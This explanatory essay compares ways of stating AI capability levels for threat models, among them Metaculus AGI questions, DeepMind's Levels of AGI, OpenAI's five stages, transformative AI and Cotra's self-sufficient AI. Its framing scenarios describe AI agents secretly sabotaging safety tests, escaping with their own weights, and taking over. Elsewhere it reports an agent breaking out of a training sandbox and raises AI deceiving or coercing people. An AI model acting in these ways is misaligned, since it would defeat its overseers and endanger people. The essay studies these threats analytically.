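# How to state the AI capability levels that threat models depend on

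## Why threat models need a way to state how capable an AI is

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often set out their concerns as threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. A threat model includes a motive (the AI's own, or that of a person directing it), an opportunity to act, and a reason why safeguards fail. It also always includes a claim about what the AI must be able to do. This capability is a prerequisite, because if no AI has it, the harm cannot happen in the way the threat model describes, however bad the motive and however weak the safeguards.

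Writers describe how capable an AI is in several ways. Some use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Others use "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or "superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Others give a number, such as how many times faster AI makes a research team. Two people can accept every step of the same argument and still disagree by years about how soon the threat will arrive, because one is picturing an AI that passes exams and the other an AI that could run a company.

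### Five scenarios

The comparison of these vocabularies needs something to test them on. Five scenarios serve for that purpose throughout, each with its own X.

- AI agents sabotage work inside the company that builds them. They write code, run experiments and review one another's output, and some of them plant flaws or spoil safety tests while appearing to do their jobs. They must be good enough for the company to rely on them, and able to hide what they do from reviewers.
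- An AI escapes and runs copies of itself. It gets its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto computers its developer does not control, then finds the money and computing power to keep going. It must be able to break out, pay its way and resist removal.
- Automated AI research feeds on itself until AI outruns human control. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and build better AI systems, which do the same work faster, until people can no longer follow or correct the result. The AI must be able to do the research with little or no human help.
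- AI systems carry out a rapid open takeover. They stop pretending to cooperate and seize control of governments, armed forces or infrastructure faster than people can organise against them. They must be able to win against resistance, including resistance from people with AI of their own.
- A takeover kills everyone. The AI must be able to reach every human population. If it is to outlast its victims it must also be self-sufficient, which means that AI systems and machines could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely with no people left to run the power stations.

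"AGI" may not be the right name for the capabilities a threat model depends on, since an AI could be able to sabotage a codebase and still be very bad at law. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, uses the term "uncontrollable AI" for a system that can get around any measure people take to correct or restrict it. It gives powerful hacking skills as one way a system might qualify without being AGI. For a similar reason, one of the forecasters in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of estimates from a forecasting group, declined to split the problem into "will we get AGI?" and "if so, will it go badly?". The forecaster wrote that there are clear cases in which the catastrophe comes before anything meets the AGI definition.

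### Two definitions of general AI, and two dates

According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), "AGI" was the rallying term of a dissenting community of researchers before business leaders adopted it. These researchers kept working towards thinking machines through the 1990s, when the field was struggling. Ben Goertzel, one of the community's pioneers, recalls that people who talked about building such machines at the time were regarded as cranks.

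Many people have since come to say AGI when they mean superintelligence, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains in Musser's article. He says this usage confuses how general a system is with how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If AGI requires only generality, it arrived some years ago. Other researchers in the same article say it has not arrived, and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that it may have arrived with its latest model.

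Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can differ by years depending on how it is defined. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has two open questions on the subject. In July 2026 the community's median date was August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". By 26 October 2026 both dates had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, but they were still more than three years apart.

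Earlier copies show a wider gap. Anthony (2020) asked the community the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The first row below comes from an October 2025 copy of that page, and the second comes from Metaculus's June 2026 question list.

| Date of copy | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | about 5 years 8 months |
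| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | about 4 years 8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | about 4 years 2 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | about 3 years 2 months |

So a writer who cited "the Metaculus date for AGI" during those twelve months could have given any year from 2027 to 2033. Of the two dates, the weaker one moved ten months later and then came back, while the stronger one only moved earlier.

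The difference lies in the criteria. An old copy of the weaker question has the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so what the site now describes as weakly general it once called AGI without qualification. The criteria in that copy call for one unified system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest;
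2. score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

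The stronger question sets a higher human standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question and its resolution criteria, uses tasks that "at least some humans" can complete. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and is adversarial, meaning the judges try to identify the machine. The system must also answer multiple-choice questions, solve programming problems and direct a robot that assembles a model car.

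The model-car requirement matters a good deal. A system that could do all the world's office work but could not control a robot body would leave the stronger question unresolved, yet it could already do most of what the sabotage, escape and research scenarios require. In October, the median forecast on a third Metaculus question was that the first superintelligent AI would come 28.1 months after "a (weak) AGI". Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI system. The sum is crude, because medians do not strictly add and only 357 people answered the third question, against about 1,900 for the general-AI one. Still, the model-car requirement is probably part of the reason superintelligence comes first in these forecasts.

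Even a single group of forecasters gives different answers for different capability levels. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave forecasts for two levels on 10 November 2026. The first is the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. All the forecasters thought this likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their estimates of the probability that it arrives before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A headline about "when AGI comes" could be based on either forecast.

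### Level, milestone and threshold

A capability level is a named degree of ability that an AI system can have or lack. A milestone is the first time an AI reaches a level, or the first time AI has some stated effect on the world. A threshold is a level at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

A capability level describes what an AI can do, such as "able to do AI research without human help". A milestone is an event, such as the day a system first reaches that level. Some milestones, such as the day people lose the power to change course, don't mention any ability. *Quickly, There's No Time*, an essay of November 2026, separates several dates that people lump together as "timelines": the arrival of a system with particular abilities, its impact on the physical world, the point of no return, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. These can fall years apart, or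 never come. The essay also quotes Lifland's worry that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months, which puzzled some readers. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon remarked that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, and others for something as mild as gradual disempowerment. Economic milestones have another weakness as a way to state capability, which the Samotsvety forecasters also raise. Economic impact probably lags behind the most advanced abilities, which may pose most of the danger.

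Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, commits itself to safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold in the policy, a dramatic acceleration in progress due to AI, was in dispute in the autumn of 2026. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

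In early November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She relies on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of two times the earlier rate is well inside that range, so the disagreement is not surprising.

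Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily mean there is danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before the danger arises.

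### Four tests of a clean reference point

A level is useful in a threat model when other people can take hold of it and mean the same thing. The yardstick here has four tests, which no standards body or research group has issued:

1. Someone defined the level in advance.
2. An outsider can check whether a system has reached it.
3. The threat model's own argument uses it.
4. It does not shift with facts unrelated to ability.

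Requiring a capability level to be defined in advance guards against redrawing the line to suit the newest model. Musser describes how the field moved the boundary of real intelligence for decades, each time a program mastered chess, Go or conversation, and how AI companies now have the opposite incentive. Metaculus does well on this test because it published its criteria years ahead. The criteria still leave some room for judgment in borderline cases. In the old copy of the weaker question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputed cases by majority vote.

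How much outsiders can check varies. The same question can resolve on a public demonstration, which anyone can judge, or on a credible statement by the developer, which few people can judge. METR had far better access at Anthropic than outsiders normally get, and reached its own conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers of the report have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR could examine for itself.

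Many familiar benchmarks fail the third test. For example, none of the five scenarios requires the AI to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Such tasks have a poor record as indicators of other abilities, although defenders of such lists, who use the tasks only as indicators, argue that a single system able to do all of them, without special training for each, would be general enough to do much else. Chess once seemed to require reasoning, until search programs that could do nothing else played it superbly. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that a practising lawyer needs. An exam that is a fair sign of competence in a person may be a much weaker sign of it in a machine. Exams are popular because they are easy to mark, so the second and third tests often conflict.

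The fourth test reveals less obvious problems. Under the weaker Metaculus criteria, a model trained on ten SAT papers cannot qualify, however good it is at mathematics. A judge in a Turing test can identify a capable model as an AI by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. In both cases the result depends on how the model was trained rather than on what it can do. Anthropic's second condition is meant to address the same difficulty, because a company that buys more chips may progress faster even if its AI has not become any better at research.

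"Uncontrollable AI" does well on the third test, because escape and takeover both depend on it directly. It does badly on the fourth, because whether an AI can get around every restraint depends on the restraints. The same model might be able to escape from a careless company but not from a careful one.

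## Ladders that compare AI with people

Each of the Metaculus questions sets a single threshold, which an AI either meets or doesn't. A ladder has several levels in a fixed order, most of them defined by comparison with what people can do. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the most detailed one in 2023. The press reported OpenAI's version in July 2024. Both run from 1 to 5, but they are less alike than the shared numbering suggests.

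### Six principles for a definition of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call their scheme "Levels of AGI". They started from nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, beginning with Turing's test, and drew out six principles that they think any definition should follow.

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. It does not matter whether a system thinks as people do or is conscious. This counts against part of the earliest definition, from a 1997 article on military technology, in which Mark Gubrud asked for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed.
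2. Judge generality and performance together. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that generality alone already made the chatbots of the day AGI. Morris and colleagues reply that a system which writes code but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough for its breadth to count.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Under this principle the model-car requirement in the stronger Metaculus question would go.
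4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law, or its owner's caution, keeps it out of the job.
5. Test on tasks that people value in real life, even where an artificial test would be easier to mark.
6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. The model here is the standard set of levels for driving automation, which the researchers credit with making discussion of self-driving cars clearer.

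### Performance and generality

The levels have two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. From Level 2 up, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare the AI only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Standard | Narrow (one task or a clearly defined set) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills) |
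|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators, compilers | people doing tasks through a computer system, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best language models on some tasks | not yet achieved |
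| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | not yet achieved; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A system's general level is the highest standard it meets on most tasks, so it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated chatbots Level 1, "Emerging AGI".

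That rating is now historical. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a model that had begun to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics one after another, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Morris and colleagues published their paper in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference in July 2024. A later revision changed the name of Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to match the term in a 2025 paper on AGI safety, but left the 2023 ratings unchanged.

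### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues add a second scale for how much autonomy people give a system, because capability alone does not determine how people will use it. Higher levels of capability "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users may choose a lower level for safety, teaching or pleasure.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | AI that would unlock it | Example risks |
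|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | none | those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and automates its dull parts | possibly Emerging Narrow AI, probably Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | possibly Competent Narrow AI, probably Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
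| 3: Collaborator | person and AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | possibly Emerging AGI, probably Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | people treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | possibly Exceptional Narrow AI, probably Expert AGI | mass job loss, society-wide ennui, decline of the belief that humans are exceptional |
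| 5: Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | probably Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), concentration of power |

Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to unlock the same autonomy. According to Morris and colleagues, this is because a general system is likely to perform unevenly across tasks. A Level 1 general system may already perform at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks, and people may reasonably give it more autonomy on those.

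### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's ladder is much shorter. The company showed it to employees at a staff meeting, and Bloomberg reported it in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the definitions from the document Bloomberg reproduced.

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, gives a fuller version, in which the system does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
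3. Agents: systems that can take actions. According to The Edge Singapore, which republished the Bloomberg story, these would act on a user's behalf for several days.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first level and "on the cusp" of the second. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and planned to adjust them based on feedback from employees, investors and the board. Later that month, according to the technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2024), the company posted that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon.

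Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still referred to "our five levels" in an interview published in January 2025 and quoted by the newsletter enlightenedspectator. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the levels since, but by 2026 its leaders were describing progress in other terms. For example, The Information reported Pachocki's forecast that OpenAI would have systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028.

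The other replacement is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes that developers use it to compare their models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The log of the perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, taken over a large body of text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI reports that its models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8.

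Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure but did not say where the first limit should be (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity is an odd choice for such a limit, because the published scores compare models only with other models, not with people. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, does not improve the score at all, although it makes models far more capable. Two systems with the same perplexity could therefore be on different rungs of either ladder.

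### What a ladder does better than a single line

The best argument for Levels of AGI is that it lets people with rival definitions see what they disagree about. Two people may agree completely about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, because they apply the term to different levels. The paper places several definitions on its scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued that AGI had already arrived, were describing Level 1. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper who helped popularise the term, uses it for about Level 2. Mustafa Suleyman's definition, which requires a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, is also about Level 2. OpenAI's charter sets a standard closer to Level 4.

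A ladder with several rungs also gives people a way to discuss dangers that come early. Someone who thinks of AGI as one event may put off all preparation until it happens. According to The Decoder, OpenAI stopped thinking of AGI as a single dramatic moment and came to treat it as a continuous process. A ladder can express this view, although it still has to divide the process into steps that may not exist.

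Separating ability from deployment is probably the most useful part for threat models. An unreleased AI could still sabotage its developer's work or escape, and a measure based on economic effects would miss it.

Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write prompts that bring out its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in use. That makes sense for a consumer product, but a threat model usually needs the higher rating, because an awkward interface will not hold back a skilled attacker or an AI acting on its own.

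### "Most tasks" and "skilled adults"

Besides the percentiles, a general rating requires a list of tasks and a rule for how many of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues supply neither, so their general ratings are less exact than the percentiles make them look. They write that a system passing the majority of a future benchmark would, for practical purposes, have reached the level. They then add that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%, and leave the figure as an open research question.

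The choice of tasks and the meaning of "most" can each move a system several levels. Suppose an AI beats 99% of skilled adults on 60 of 100 tasks, but only 40% of skilled adults on the other 40. If "most" means more than half, the AI is Exceptional AGI, Level 4. If it must reach the standard on 90 tasks, it doesn't qualify even as Competent and drops to Level 1. Under the looser rule, adding 50 more tasks of the kind it is bad at would also drop it to Level 1, because the 60 tasks it does well would then be only 40% of the list.

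Until someone builds a benchmark for general intelligence, an outsider cannot check a claim that a model has reached Expert AGI. The researchers have a reasonable defence for not supplying one. Nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do, so they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they did not think one group should write it alone. People's abilities are also uneven, and we still call people generally intelligent. Ruling a system out is easier than ruling it in, because a tester need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

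Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would tell us little. The same reasoning suits the takeover scenario, where the people resisting would have AI of their own. But allowing tools makes the levels unstable. If skilled adults get better every year because their software does, an unchanged system can fall from the 90th percentile to the 50th. The level then fails the test of not shifting with facts unrelated to ability.

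### Kinds of ability and degrees of ability

OpenAI's stages have a different fault. They are different kinds of thing (conversation, reasoning, action, invention and running an organization), whereas DeepMind's levels are increasing degrees of the same thing. Only the second stage, reasoning, has a human standard, which is a person with a doctorate and no tools.

AI may not reach the stages in order. A bakery is an organization, but nobody in it needs a doctorate or has to invent anything. An AI that could handle a bakery's orders, accounts and staff rota would arguably reach Stage 5 while failing Stage 2. Invention can also come out of order, since AlphaFold was helping scientists before ChatGPT existed and cannot hold a conversation. A defender could say that OpenAI meant general-purpose systems, with each stage including the ones below it. That would fix the definitions, but it would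 make the ladder a forecast of which abilities will come first, and the one-line descriptions include no argument for that forecast.

The top stage is the vaguest. No single person can do the work of a large drug company, which employs thousands of specialists in chemistry, law, medicine and finance, so an AI that did all of it would arguably be superintelligent. It might do so by running many copies in parallel, each about as capable as an ordinary worker, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts as one form of superintelligence. An AI that did all the work of the bakery may be well below the best humans at everything. Goldman notes that OpenAI has also described superintelligence as more intelligent than all humans combined, and even an AI that did the drug company's work would fall far short of that standard.

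Goldman's main complaint is that the list includes neither AGI nor superintelligence. She wonders whether OpenAI would declare AGI at Stage 4, Stage 5 or an unlisted Stage 6, and suspects that the vagueness suited the company. Her evidence is circumstantial, but money was at stake, because at the time OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not extend to AGI. Altman did not settle the question in January 2025, when he said that one could find people who would call each of the five levels AGI.

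Axios worried that "human-level problem solving" would be as hard to pin down as AGI itself. The staff meeting supports that concern, because OpenAI's leaders placed their own systems on their own scale without a published test that anyone else could run.

Olivier Toubia, a Columbia Business School professor quoted by Fanatical Futurist, objects that every stage except reasoning is more about business uses than science. He thinks the list looks more like a plan to make human workers obsolete than a route to AGI. That is a fair criticism of a scientific scale, but for threat models the focus on business uses is almost an advantage. An AI that can act for days on someone's behalf inside a company is close to what the sabotage scenario requires, and "Agents" describes it better than any percentile does.

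### Dangers attached to rungs

Morris and colleagues think that below Expert AGI, risks will come mostly from what people do with AI, including deliberate misuse. At Expert AGI, they expect economic disruption and job losses, but fewer harms from AI mistakes. They think extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence.

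This fits the open takeover scenario fairly well, since winning against organised resistance probably takes ability across many fields. It fits sabotage badly, because an AI could spoil a safety test while doing poorly on most other tasks. The researchers recognise that the order in which abilities arrive matters, for example if an AI learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns to reason about ethics. They recommend that developers publish a model's mixture of levels instead of a single one. Google DeepMind has since proposed a profile of separate cognitive abilities.

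The autonomy scale also has a gap for the escape scenario, because it describes how much independence designers and users decide to allow, and an escaping AI takes independence that nobody allowed it. (Axios wrote that neither company's ladder dealt with autonomy, which overlooks this scale.) In September 2026, Constantin reports, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got out of a training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The designers had not chosen to give the agent that much autonomy, so the level they chose would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

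In their definition of the top autonomy level, Morris and colleagues implicitly assume that a fully autonomous AI can act in an aligned way without constant oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet they also list misalignment as a risk of that level. An AI that escaped and worked against its makers would be fully autonomous in the ordinary sense but would not meet their definition. Anyone modelling an escape would need a separate scale for the autonomy an AI could take for itself, which the paper does not provide.

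## Milestones defined by what AI does to the world

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's capability levels mostly rate what a system can do. Other writers define their terms by a change that AI causes in the world, such as making the economy grow ten times faster. These definitions don't specify which abilities the AI must have, so an AI with large gaps in what it can do still qualifies if its effect is big enough.

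### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI, the kind that most concerned Open Philanthropy, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, and Karnofsky was deciding where to give money, so he started from how many people a development would affect and how deeply. This definition let him set aside arguments about machine consciousness and include AI that outperforms people in only a few important fields.

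He admitted that this definition leaves a lot to judgment and added a more detailed one, under which an AI counts if it meets at least one of three conditions.

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
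- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The condition about jobs describes what AI can do at a given price, so a tester could in principle check it before any employer bought the system. Nobody could confirm the condition about surveillance and weapons until the world had changed. Karnofsky noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

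Many readers thought he meant something much smaller. Open Philanthropy later published a clarification, because business writers use "fourth industrial revolution" for far more modest changes. The clarification charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

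### From an effect to a date

In 2020, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), she defined it by a tenfold increase in the speed of economic growth, from about 3% a year today to about 32%, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Daniel Filan, her interviewer, objected that this didn't specify what the program would look like or do. Cotra agreed that the definition lacked concreteness, but she still found it useful for explaining what she cared about, because it avoided debates over whether the AI would be a single program or could feel love. She and her colleagues used more specific pictures when they discussed strategy.

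The forecast needed a specific picture too, and Cotra built one in four steps.

1. She imagined a single model that would cause the speed-up if many copies of it went to work in the world of 2020. A virtual person who could do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a human would be enough, she thought, and probably slightly more than enough.
2. She used the human brain as a guide to the size of the model. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second, which assumes about one operation per second for each synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. She then made the model ten times larger, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.
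3. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. Three versions of the calculation ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³.
4. She estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets.

The median date in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was 2052, and her estimates of the computation required for TAI spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her premises impressively accurate but concludes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

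So to get a date, Cotra had to turn the effect into an ability, and the ability into an amount of computation. Strictly, 2052 is when she expected somebody to be able to afford to train a model with that ability. She pointed out that the transformation could come earlier, through many specialised models working together, or later, if developers lacked the right training data. Karnofsky also focused on an ability. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he concentrated on what he calls PASTA, meaning AI that can essentially automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose this ability because he expected the effect to follow from it.

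### Degrees of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Drawing on economic history for a firmer definition, they argue that transformative changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. For example, any attempt to get rid of electricity now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that many people would probably die. They distinguish three levels of irreversible change by how many parts of life it affects and how extreme it is.

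| Level | Change it could cause | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare | nuclear weapons | surveillance systems, drone swarms |
| Transformative | irreversible, across most important aspects of life | electricity, the internal combustion engine | practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
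| Radically transformative | as above, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress | the agricultural and industrial revolutions | systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for AI with an impact on the scale of electricity. Karnofsky uses the same term for change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which matches their "radically transformative AI". A writer who uses the phrase without saying whose definition applies could therefore mislead readers about the size of the impact.

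All three levels are defined by AI's *potential* to cause the change, since nobody can be sure of the result beforehand. People can therefore use the term before the damage occurs. But the definitions lose the main advantage of a milestone stated as an effect, which is that anyone can see when it has happened. Until a war is fought with drone swarms, experts can disagree about whether the swarms have the potential to change warfare permanently.

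### "Most economically valuable work"

The OpenAI charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes an ability, but which abilities matter depends on their economic value. "Most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of tasks, and it is unclear whether plumbing and nursing count. In late 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met the definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine.

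The definition also shifts as people use AI. Once software does a job almost for free, the job may no longer be economically valuable, and it drops out of the comparison. An AI could automate half of today's paid work and then be judged only against the work it cannot do. Karnofsky avoided this by tying his condition to the jobs of 2016, whatever happens to them afterwards.

The clause that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence needed a more exact definition of AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to provide one. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April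 2026 the two companies agreed on payments that no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

The profit figure is far more precise than the charter, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Profits depend on prices, competitors and sales staff as well as on what the model can do. A mediocre model with no rivals might reach $100 billion sooner than an excellent one in a market with many competitors.

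### AI that could carry on without people

Cotra now tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks is too easy to water down. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), she proposed a different milestone. It is reached when a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, could keep making more copies of itself until the population reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died.

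Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had suggested a similar working definition of AGI, but Cotra's milestone requires the machines to be in place already. An AI might be clever enough to run every power station by controlling robots while people still do the building and repairs. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to make enough robots before the electricity failed, although Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution.

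According to Cotra, such a population would have to maintain and eventually replace its power supply, its chips and the buildings that house them just to keep running. Making more copies could be easy at first, because the AIs could compress themselves into smaller models and fit more copies on the same hardware. Once they could compress themselves no further, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

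Growing by many orders of magnitude would be harder still. The AIs would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects them to advance far beyond human science in doing so. She suggests they might end up running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

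She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that care about surviving would have a reason not to kill everyone before they were self-sufficient, because they would destroy themselves too. She considered a more direct milestone, the point at which AI systems could take over if they worked together, but found it confusing because people disagree about what counts as a takeover.

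Cotra acknowledges that AIs might control the world while still relying on people for physical work, or might reach self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. She says developers certainly shouldn't wait for the milestone before adopting safety measures. She also finds the milestone useful for thinking about current models, because an AI that attempted a takeover today would have to become less dependent on people, and its developers could watch for signs of that.

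She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. On that forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI population could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

### Robots and tacit knowledge

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robotics and self-driving cars, thinks this is much too soon. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

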